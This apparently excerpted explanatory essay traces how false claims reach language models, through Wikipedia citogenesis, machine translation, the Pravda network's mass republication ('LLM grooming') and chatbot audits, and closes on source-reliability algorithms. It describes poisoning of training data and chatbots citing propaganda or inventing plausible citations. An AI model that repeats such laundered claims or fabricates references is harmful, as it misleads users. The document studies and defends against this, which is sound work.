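A model released since 2024 may have learned about bixonimania from its training text as well, so the two routes are now harder to tell apart. The best models to test are those, such as Claude Fable 5, whose training data ends between November 2024, when the *Cureus* article appeared, and March 2026, when the journal retracted it. Models with later cutoffs may have learned from the debunking too.

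To test whether a model learned about bixonimania in training, a tester can turn off search and ask which skin types the disease affects most. Nobody would guess Q and Z, so a model that gives that answer must have learned it from the May preprint or a copy of it. The same question can be put to an older model whose training data ends before 16 March 2024. The disease can't be in that model's training data, so any confident answer shows how much a model makes up when given an unfamiliar medical name.

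A negative result would be weaker evidence. The false claim appeared on perhaps half a dozen pages, and models are poor at recalling such rare claims, so a model could have been trained on every page about bixonimania and still fail to recall the disease.

An open model such as Olmo 3 would allow a more direct check, because its training data can be searched. The web pages in that data are recent enough to include the blog posts, both preprints and the *Cureus* article. Any match for "bixonimania" would trace back to the experiment, since the word has no other origin. Suppose the pages are there. If the model names the disease from a list of symptoms without searching the web, it learned the error in training, possibly despite the words "made-up" in the same text. If it shows no sign of having learned the word, half a dozen copies were too few for a model of that size.

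## Wikipedia: claims that return as their own sources, and errors added in translation

Bixonimania spread in one direction, from invented preprints to a journal article, but a false claim on Wikipedia can return as its own source. Someone adds the claim to an article without a source, a journalist or author repeats it in print, and a later editor cites that publication. This loop is usually called *citogenesis*, a term the web comic xkcd coined in 2011. It is a form of citation laundering, in which a claim gains authority from its own copies. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of known cases, but according to Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, the loop is so hard to detect that nobody can say how common it is.

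### Sir Malcolm Thornhill and the cardboard box

In early 2007, Wikipedia's article on the cardboard box said that the first commercial cardboard box came from England in 1817. It correctly cited a fact sheet on the history of packaging by Paula Hook and Joe Heimlich of Ohio State University. On 26 January 2007, an account that was active for a single day added the name Sir Malcolm Thornhill to the sentence, according to *Talk:Cardboard box*, the page where Wikipedia editors discuss the article. The fact sheet did not mention him, but the citation now appeared to support both the date and the name.

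In January 2008 an editor with the username Dicklyon removed the name, and at least four accounts put it back without explanation. One defender then claimed that the *Ohio Journal of Science* supported it. Dicklyon searched the web, Google's book search and Google Scholar and found nothing connecting Thornhill with boxes or that journal. The defender also argued that the name was more likely to be correct because several editors had added it. This mistakes copies for confirmation, and at least some of those editors seem to have been pranksters.

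Meanwhile, the name had reached print. In June 2009 Dicklyon found a book published that year that called Thornhill the inventor, and wrote to ask the author for a source but received no reply. Another 2009 book, Jack Challoner's *1001 Inventions That Changed the World*, also named him. In May 2016, nine years after the first edit, a new account added Thornhill to the article again and cited page 268 of Challoner's book, so the article now cited a book for a claim that had started in the article. Dicklyon removed the citation seven months later.

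Ten days later Dicklyon obtained the book and found that it did credit Thornhill, but still rejected it as a source because the name had been on Wikipedia since 2007 and nobody had found an earlier source. The book also gave no source. It described the 1817 box as the "first commercial cardboard box", the same phrase as in the Ohio fact sheet, so its author probably took the name and the date together from Wikipedia or from a site that had copied it.

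In January 2017, Dicklyon found a better source, a 1967 history of packaging by Alec Davis. Davis traced the 1817 date to a 1922 series of articles in a trade journal, the *Paper Container*. According to the series, the oldest English box-making business known by name was M. Treverton & Son. Wikipedia's article now mentions that firm.

The hoax probably began at a school. In 2023 several people, one of them a former pupil, wrote on a Wikipedia talk page that Malcolm Thornhill was a computing teacher in Kent. They disagreed about whether he or his pupils had made the first edit, and nobody has verified the story, but it would explain why the edits continued for so long. By 2021 the editor Dicklyon had listed 23 accounts and internet addresses that had promoted Thornhill or harassed Dicklyon over him.

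Deleting the name from Wikipedia did not remove it from other sites. In about 2020, Fone's *Curious Questions* column in the magazine *Country Life* credited "a British industrialist, Sir Malcolm Thornhill" without expressing any doubt. Today I Found Out's *The Invention of the Cardboard Box* noted that there is "scant evidence" of who he was, but still presented him as a candidate. Gizmodo's *How the cardboard box was invented* contains the same paragraph word for word. A program that counts pages would find three publications that mention Thornhill, although two share the same text and none gives evidence that he existed. Rajapack, a packaging company, did look into the claim in *Who invented the Cardboard Box?* (2024) and called it disproved.

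### The toaster hoax

The best-known case is Alan MacMasters, the supposed Scottish inventor of the electric toaster. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a university lecturer warned a class on 6 February 2012 not to rely on Wikipedia and mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex replaced the friend's name with that of the classmate beside him, Alan MacMasters, and added that the toaster was invented in Edinburgh in 1893.

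In February 2013 Alex wrote a whole article about MacMasters, with an edited photograph of himself as the portrait. Newspapers and more than a dozen books repeated the story, and the Bank of England included MacMasters on a list of nominees for its £50 note. Alex kept inventing details, waited for the media to repeat them, and then cited their reports.

The article's many references did not expose the hoax. In July 2022 a 15-year-old boy in Kent posted on Reddit that the photograph looked edited. When the post reached a forum of Wikipedia critics, editors learned of it and nominated the article for deletion within a day.

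### Why it is not enough that a source exists

The sources cited for Thornhill's name in 2007 and 2016 both existed, so checking only that they existed would not have exposed the error. The 2007 source, a fact sheet, did not mention him, so anyone who opened it could have seen the problem. In 2016, even reading the source would not have helped, because Challoner's book named Thornhill on the page cited. The remaining check is whether the source's author could have taken the claim from Wikipedia.

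Dates are the best evidence of circular sourcing. Wikipedia's edit history records when each statement entered an article, and a source published earlier cannot have copied it from there. If every known source is later, the claim may have begun on Wikipedia. A program could flag such statements, but many would be true, since editors often add a correct fact first and find a source afterwards. Someone would still have to look for an older record, as Dicklyon did.

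Authors who copy from Wikipedia rarely make the copying easy to trace. For years, Wikipedia's article on Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* claimed that the novel had sold 200 million copies, a figure with no basis. The Signpost (2016), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports the historian Peter Thonemann's finding that the BBC and four national newspapers had apparently taken the number from Wikipedia without citing it. An editor questioned the figure in May 2009, but it stayed until 4 December 2014. By then, an editor could have cited any of these five well-regarded news organisations to support the figure.

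Language models have made it easier to produce citations to real sources that do not support the claim. The Signpost's *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (2026) lists real biomedical papers cited in unrelated articles. A paper on photosynthesis is cited in the list of Chicago's tallest buildings, and a study of rat livers in a list of Disney television films. The proposed explanation is that models have learned the format of an encyclopedia reference and fill it in with a valid identification number. A program that checks whether the number exists would accept all of these references.

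Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires anyone who adds or restores a statement to supply a source other than Wikipedia itself, sites that mirror it or publications that rely on it. Dicklyon applied this rule in 2008, before either book came to light, by refusing to count the web pages that had copied Thornhill's name. Editors also put a notice on an affected article's talk page to warn that circular reporting has occurred.

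These measures work only once someone suspects a loop, because until then a copied claim in a published book looks like any other. Some loops come to light only because someone confesses. According to Inverse, the journalist Andreas Kopietz invented a nickname for a Berlin street, "Stalin's toilet", while editing Wikipedia, and the media repeated it until he admitted he had made it up.

### Errors added in translation

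Translation also copies claims into other languages, and it can add errors that the original did not contain. In early 2026 Wikipedia's editors argued over both problems in the work of the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models.

The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, describes its method in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026). A translator chooses an article, has a model draft the translation, checks the facts and citations, and publishes the result. About 80 translators published 10,000 articles this way in three years.

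Editors complained about how the translations were checked. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft on the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, that cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin. The editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found nothing about the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list under discussion and found swapped sources and unexplained sentences with no source. In the article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material.

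Lebleu made the spot check to measure the error rate, and said that the errors were not cherry-picked. The published account gives neither the rate nor the number of articles checked. Several faults in a handful of articles are good evidence that the association's review failed more than once, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate across all 10,000 articles.

Zimmermann's figures do not settle the question either. He says that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for such problems, and that a systematic failure would have led to mass deletions. But editors can flag only the problems they notice, and a wrong page reference shows only when someone opens the book, so the true share of faulty articles could be much higher than 1%.

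His other evidence is a study of 119 articles in ten language pairs, which OKA carried out in late 2025 with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organisation. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems that the AI had introduced and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. The study shows that an unchecked AI translation is unfit to publish, as Zimmermann himself concludes. But it didn't measure the errors that translators missed, which were the subject of the dispute.

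The study also recorded 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. At that pace, a translator working 40 hours a week would finish four or five articles. According to 404 Media, OKA's job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. Zimmermann replied that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas, and that some of the problem cases came from individual translators who worked unusually fast. Still, a translator who aimed for 20 articles of similar length in a 40-hour week would have had about two hours for each, compared with nine in the study.

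Editors decided not to ban the association, but they will block any OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification and then adds more such content. Editors may delete a blocked translator's work without checking each claim, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

OKA has also tightened its own rules. Translators may now translate a sentence only after checking that its cited source supports it, and a second language model compares each translation with the original. The comparison should catch an added sentence or a swapped reference, but it cannot catch an error in the original article, because a faithful translation will repeat it. Checking the sources is better protection. It would have kept out Thornhill's name as it stood in 2007, but not in 2016, when Challoner's book supported it.

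Editors of the English Wikipedia voted on 20 March 2026 to bar the use of language models to write or revise articles, according to QOSHE's *Wikipedia is shutting the door on AI-written articles* (2026). The policy still allows their use for basic copyediting and translation, but translators must know the original language well enough to check the translation's accuracy, according to *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* (2026). Wikipedia already contained some machine-written text before the vote. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors so that they wrongly flagged only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles.

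### Wikipedias in small languages

The rule that translators must know both languages is hard to enforce where an edition has few fluent editors. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that people had filled some editions with machine translations in languages they could not read. Volunteers who worked on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

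The Greenlandic edition is the clearest example. When Kenneth Wehr began managing it, he found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of it. He deleted most of the articles, but machine-translated text kept arriving. Wehr eventually asked Wikimedia's language committee to close the edition, and the committee agreed in 2025, citing the nonsense that AI tools had produced.

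An error matters more in such a language because there is less text to outweigh it. A model trained on English may learn a wrong date from one page and the right one from hundreds of others. If the only Greenlandic page on a subject gives the wrong date, the model has no correct Greenlandic example. A model also trained on English may still learn the right date, but the English pages won't teach it correct Greenlandic. If a Greenlandic page contains invented words and faulty grammar, the model learns those as part of the language.

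This creates a second loop, in which a translation system takes the place of the journalist. Developers often train translation systems on Wikipedia because it is one of the few large collections of online text in many small languages. A system trained on bad translations produces more of them, and well-meaning editors paste them into new articles, which the next system learns from. Since July 2023, Wikimedia has made translation easier with its own tool, MinT, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*.

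### How far an error travels

An error on Wikipedia reaches language models by more routes than an error on most other sites. Developers often add a separate copy of the encyclopedia to the pages they take from a web crawl, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, and some give it extra weight. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, training covered the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone republish its articles, so other sites carry copies, some of which keep a false statement long after Wikipedia's editors have deleted it.

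Chatbots also consult Wikipedia while they answer. Zimmermann reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* that AI tools increasingly do this, and that human traffic to the site has fallen by 8% while bot traffic has grown by 50%. A chatbot that looks up MacMasters there now finds an account of the hoax.

Chatbots have also begun to consult Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model Grok writes the articles, and readers can request changes but cannot edit the text. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* summarises a *Guardian* investigation, which found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, sometimes cited Grokipedia on less common subjects, including Iranian politics and the British historian Richard Evans.

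These citations are evidence that ChatGPT retrieved Grokipedia pages, not that it was trained on them. They do not show that the answers were wrong, but a citation to Grokipedia adds little support if the article is a copy. At launch, Grokipedia had adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia, some almost word for word, so it could copy an error that ChatGPT would then repeat with what looks like a separate source.

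The *Guardian*'s reporters could trace the answers because ChatGPT displayed its sources. If a journalist repeats such an answer without the link, readers can't trace it, just as they couldn't when newspapers printed the Dickens figure. A Wikipedia editor could then cite the journalist's article in good faith.

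## The Pravda network and machine-written sites: one text on many domains

A *content farm* is a website, or a group of websites under one owner, that publishes large amounts of cheap text, most of it copied or machine-written, to attract visitors from search engines, usually for advertising money. When a newspaper repeats an error from Wikipedia, a person has to read the article and rewrite the sentence, but a content farm uses software for this. Each page earns very little, but a copied page costs almost nothing, so the owner gains by publishing as many as possible. Because a false page earns as much as a true one, the owner has little reason to check copied claims.

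Rewriting and translation can turn one text into many pages. Suppose the owner of 20 such sites copies the Harnwick hotel's page. If software rewrites the text for each site and translates each version into five other languages, the web gains 120 pages that date the town to 1724. All of them belong to one republication chain, but their addresses, titles and wording differ.

### The Pravda network

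Political operations use the same technique. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites that the French government agency Viginum exposed in February 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that Viginum traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

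The Pravda network only republishes articles. Its software copies them from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them and posts them. Some of the stories are deliberate inventions, such as the claim that President Zelensky spent Western military aid on a retreat that Hitler had used. As with an honest mistake, copying these stories adds pages that repeat the claim but no independent reports of it.

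In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, listed 182 domains and subdomains in the Pravda network in its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*. Many of these redirect to one another, leaving 97 separate sites. Most target a country, and others target a head of state, an organisation such as NATO, or the speakers of one of twelve languages. Most of the non-English sites also offer an English version, and the researchers found identical articles on the sites for North Korea and Syria.

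The project's best-known figure, more than 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation. Its researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in late January or early February 2025. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, which implies roughly 20,000 every two days for the whole network. One Serbian-language site published 1,112 of these, and without it the same method would give about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten together. Output varies so much between sites that a sample of ten can indicate only the order of magnitude. *Link by link* (2025), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports that the network had published more than 6 million articles in total by November 2025.

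The 3.6 million figure changed meaning as others repeated it. The American Sunlight Project estimated it as a yearly rate, based on two weeks in 2025. Eight days after that report came out, NewsGuard gave it as the network's output in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, states in a passage about keeping propaganda out of training data that the network published over 3.6 million articles "in 2024 alone". The change resembles what Greenberg called citation transmutation.

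Few people read the sites. NewsGuard reports an average of 955 unique visitors a month for one English-language site, and the American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function and scrolled badly. The project concluded that their most likely audience was the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and training data, and called the technique *LLM grooming* (LLM stands for large language model). But a low-budget automated site is unpleasant to use whoever it is meant for, and the project also lists two other possible motives, saturating the web and making claims familiar by repeating them through many apparent sources.

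Better-regarded sites also link to the network. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the American think tank Atlantic Council's DFRLab and its partners, counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A Wikipedia editor who cites a Pravda page for a claim that began on Telegram completes a citation-laundering chain.

### Two audits with different answers

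To measure the effect on chatbots, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and tested each one on ten chatbots with three kinds of prompt. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt assumed that the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. When NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

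*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found far less repetition. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the claim.

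The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he did and requested a yes or no. In an audit of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, Maristany de las Casas (2025, *Talking points*) found Russian state-attributed sources cited in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions demanding evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in that audit led to the Pravda network.

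The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim without refuting it, even if the answer advised caution. The later study also reused five of NewsGuard's claims more than six weeks after NewsGuard had published refutations, which the chatbots could by then find. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its results for each style of question, so readers can't calculate its rate for innocent questions, the nearest equivalent to the 5%.

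Both audits used only questions about known falsehoods, so neither rate measures how often an ordinary user encounters one. The averages also don't show differences between products. NewsGuard reported that in a May 2025 audit of Pravda claims, Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers and never cited the network when it did so.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations they found to *data voids*, topics on which almost no other pages exist, or at least no reliable ones, so a chatbot searching for them has little to choose from. Three of the 13 questions concerned widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. Five questions used details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. These questions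 led to 20 of the 34 citations, and those based on NewsGuard's claims led to the other 14. Bixonimania was also a data void.

Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and grooming as rival explanations because they expect successful grooming to make chatbots cite Pravda sites on all kinds of questions. That expectation is doubtful for chatbots that search. Mass copying should succeed first where it has the least competition, so both explanations predict citations on obscure topics. They also argue that the network does not seek out data voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But an operator who publishes on everything will fill many voids without looking for them. The study is better evidence about the size of the effect than about its cause. In April 2025, the network's millions of pages had not displaced well-covered facts in the four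 chatbots' answers.

Most of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not cite the Pravda network. Gemini gave 14 of them and never cited the network. Copilot and Grok-2 gave all 34 citations of it.

### Whether the network has reached training data

The links to Pravda pages suggest that the chatbots found those pages through web search. Neither audit turned search off, so neither can show that a model learned a claim in training. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked to Pravda stories, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers did not. Some of the chatbots show no sources, and the others could have taken the claim from RT, from their training or from the question itself. NewsGuard notes that blocking the network's domains would not remove its claims, because the original publishers are elsewhere on the web.

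Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the overall rate of false answers NewsGuard found in chatbots doubled in the year to August 2025. In that period companies gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Web access is a likely cause, but the rate alone can't separate its effect from that of declining fewer questions.

Common Crawl is a source of training data for language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that it held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its own addresses, which makes its pages easy for a crawler to collect. Forty thousand pages are very few beside the 2.2 billion in a single crawl, but they could make up most of a model's training text on a claim that hardly any other sites mention.

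The researchers could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda pages. They needed a large model that simply continues text, and the one they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of the articles existed. They instead tested older propaganda, giving the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, the site of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is consistent with the RT result. For Pravda, the researchers found only that its pages are in Common Crawl, from which developers select training data.

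Stronger evidence for the training route comes from China, where newspapers print government-scripted articles. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that states shape models' answers by controlling the text the models learn from. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, they compared 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from a Communist Party study app with CulturaX, an open training corpus. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents matched, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The matching relied on shared five-word sequences, as *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains, so it would miss a thorough rewrite. Such text can reach language models without being aimed at them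 because it is already widespread on the Chinese web.

### Audits in 2026

The closest equivalent to the Pravda audits in 2026 concerns another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, gives the total as 3,000 answers. Of these, 16.6% treated the group's material as legitimate or endorsed it, 52% rejected or debunked the claims, and 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

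One of the claims was that Ukraine uses dead soldiers in meat products. Few reputable outlets would cover such a story, so the questions were likely to involve data voids. Several of the models were also small or old. OpenAI replied that its model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had never been used in the public version of ChatGPT.

The other audits of 2026 are broader. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims from the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. A March report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That figure is based on the sources the chatbots cited, and a state-aligned outlet can report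 an event correctly. Neither audit measures the Pravda network separately, and no published audit appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on the network's claims with search switched off.

### How much of the web machines write

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. They used 71 Common Crawl releases from January 2019 to August 2026. From each release, they sampled up to 20,000 domains, in six groups based on how well other sites link to them, and then drew pages at random from each domain. They weighted the results to represent the whole archive.

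Two programs judged the pages. One had learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing, and it scored every page. The other, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, scored only pages with English text. Such detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages that they flag is not the share that AI wrote. If *p* is the true share, *s* the proportion of AI pages that a detector catches and *f* the proportion of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

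share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and therefore *p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The researchers measured *f* on pages from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text and nearly every flag was a mistake. For the main detector, *f* was 4.5% on pages entirely in English and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. They measured *s* on texts of known origin, and the same detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts. If it flagged 25% of a group of English pages, the formula would give a true share of about 30%. The full calculation applies the same idea to many kinds of page at once and carries the uncertainty in *s* and *f* into the result.

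The correction is much less reliable for other languages, where the detector caught only 36.3% of AI texts. The test texts came from 2023 models and did not include French, Spanish or Japanese. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI text, against 17.0% of pages without English. If current models are harder to detect than those from 2023, the 17.0% estimate is too low and the real gap is smaller.

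The growth of AI text is speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. AI text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The two least connected groups of sites account for 79% of the increase since 2021. They include content farms, but also the sites of dog walkers, roofing contractors and hair salons, which can use a chatbot to describe their prices without copying an error from another site.

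Mass translation was common before chatbots. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Brian Thompson and colleagues examined billions of sentences that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. More than half existed in three or more languages. Sentences that appeared in many languages had worse translations, which suggested that machines had produced them. Thompson and colleagues also found signs that the most widely translated text was low-quality English. In languages with little text online, such translations made up a large part of it.

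## Knowledge-Based Trust: scoring sources and discounting copies

Counting pages gives the wrong answer when one operator can put a false date on 120 of them. A better method would weigh each source by how often it is right and give copies almost no weight. Database researchers worked out how to do this for websites that disagree about the same facts, such as bookshops that list different authors for one book. Xin Luna Dong, a computer scientist then at AT&T Labs, published the central method with two colleagues in 2009. In 2015 a Google team that included Dong applied part of it to 119 million web pages.

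### Estimating truth and reliability together

Measuring a site's reliability requires knowing which of its claims are true, but judging those claims requires knowing which sites are reliable. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava address this problem in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) by starting from a guess and improving it in rounds. In *Data Fusion* (2015), they call the circular dependence a "chicken-and-egg problem".

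The program first gives every site the same reliability, for example 0.8. In each round it estimates which sites copied from one another, then how probable each claimed value is, and resets each site's reliability to the average probability of its claims. A site that made mostly improbable claims counts for less in the next round, which changes the probabilities again. The program stops when the reliabilities settle. It also stops if the answers start to alternate, because nobody has proved that the rounds always settle.

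The 2009 paper tries this on five sites that list the employers of five database researchers. Site 1 is right about all five. Sites 4 and 5 copy Site 3, which is wrong about three of the researchers, and Site 5 adds a mistake of its own. A majority vote therefore gets three employers wrong. The table shows the program's reliability estimate for each site after 1, 4 and 11 rounds.

| Site | Share of claims that are true | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
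|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Site 2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Site 3 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Site 4, copies Site 3 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Site 5, copies Site 3 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

After one round, the three sites with the copied errors scored slightly higher than Site 1, which was always right. Site 1's score then rose because Site 2 had independently given the same answer for two of the disputed employers. By the fourth round the program had all five employers right, and by the eleventh its estimates of the sites' accuracy were close to the true values, which it had not been given. If the program had ignored copying, it would have rated Sites 3 and 4 as the most accurate, which would have given their errors more weight in each later round.

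### The weight of a source

Suppose that a fact has one true value and *n* possible wrong ones, all equally likely to occur by mistake. A source with reliability *A* gives the true value with probability *A* and any particular wrong value with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Dividing the first by the second shows how strongly the source's word favours a value, and the logarithm of that ratio is the source's weight:

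weight = ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*)).

Using logarithms lets the program add the weights of all the sources that give a value. If the total for a value is *C*, the probability that the value is true is e^*C* divided by the sum of e^*C* over all *n* + 1 possible values. A value that no source gives has a total of 0.

The weight rises with *n* because sources that err independently are less likely to pick the same wrong value when there are more to choose from. It falls to zero at a reliability of 1/(*n* + 1). With ten possible wrong values, even a source that is right only one time in ten has a small positive weight. Many mediocre sources can therefore outweigh a good one, as they should if they are independent.

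Suppose that ten wrong founding years are possible for Harnwick. The archivist's page, with a reliability of 0.8, gives the true year, 1742. Its weight is ln(8/0.2) = 3.69. Three travel sites, each with a reliability of 0.6, give 1724. Each has a weight of ln(6/0.4) = 2.71, for a total of 8.12. With these weights, the probability of 1724 is 98.6%.

Now suppose that two of the travel sites copied the third. A copier may still have checked some facts itself, so Dong and colleagues reduce its vote instead of deleting it. If *P* is the probability that two sources are linked by copying, and *c* is the share of a copier's values that it copies, then the copier keeps

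1 − *cP*

of its weight. If *c* is 0.9 and the program is certain of the copying, each of the two copiers keeps a tenth, or 0.27. The total for 1724 drops to 2.71 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 3.25, and 1742 wins with 3.69.

The correct year, 1742, now wins narrowly, with a probability of about 53% against 34% for 1724. The rest is spread over the nine years that no site gave. Discounting the copies removes false confirmation but adds no evidence for 1742, which still only one page supports. The full method also compares the two copiers with each other. If it linked them as firmly as it linked each to the original, one would keep only a hundredth of its weight, and the total for 1724 would be 3.01.

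### Why shared errors reveal copying

Websites rarely disclose copying, so the program has to infer it from what they claim. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared true values, because two accurate sites agree on most things even if neither copied the other. Two independent sources, each with a reliability of 0.6, both give the true value 36% of the time and, with ten possible wrong values, the same wrong value only 1.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 10). If one copied everything from the other, those figures would be 60% and 40%. A shared true value is thus 1.7 times as likely under copying as under independence, and a shared false value 25 times as likely.

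Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, give an example in which ten sources list the capitals of US states. Two inaccurate sources both give Atlantic City for New Jersey, New York City for New York and Miami for Florida. Each shared error adds between 3.8 and 3.9 to the evidence for copying, on a logarithmic scale. Their correct agreement on Phoenix adds 1.6, and their disagreement on Texas subtracts 1.6. The resulting probability that they are independent is 0.00004. Two highly accurate sources in the example share four capitals, all correct, and each adds about 0.01. The probability that these two are independent is 0.79, almost the same as the probability assumed before the comparison.

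*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains how to tell which of two sites copied the other. The program compares the claims the sites share with the rest of each site's claims. If a site is much more or less accurate on the shared claims than on its other claims, it probably took the shared ones from the other site.

The program has to look for copying in the first round. If it counted votes first, an error with many copies would win, and the program would treat it as true. The copiers would then seem to share only true values, and the program would lose the evidence that they copied.

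### Tests on bookshops, flights and stocks

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 books against the authors on the covers. The most common author list was right for 71 of the 100. Weighting the shops by reliability raised that to 79, and discounting copies alone raised it to 83. Combining the two raised it to 87, or 89 when the program also allowed for similar spellings. A vote among the ten most-copied shops was right only 58% of the time.

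*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared fifteen weighting methods on data collected in 2011 from 38 flight-information sites and 55 stock-price sites. On the flight data, a simple vote was right for 86.4% of the facts checked. Several groups of flight sites shared their data, and one group of four was only 53% accurate. Keeping a single site from each group raised the vote's accuracy to 92.7%.

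Of the fourteen methods that weighted sources but ignored copying, eleven did worse on the flight data than the simple vote. Sites in each copying group agreed with each other, so these methods rated them highly and gave lower ratings to the sites that were right. The one method that discounted copies scored 94.3%, the best result.

On the stock data, by contrast, the discount scored 89.2%, below the simple vote's 90.8%. The detector treated numbers that differed slightly from the accepted one as errors, so honest sites that rounded in the same way looked like copiers. Given the sites' true reliabilities and the known copying groups, the same method scored 95.8%. The discount therefore needs good estimates of who copied whom, and bad ones can make it less accurate than a simple vote.

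### Google's test on the web

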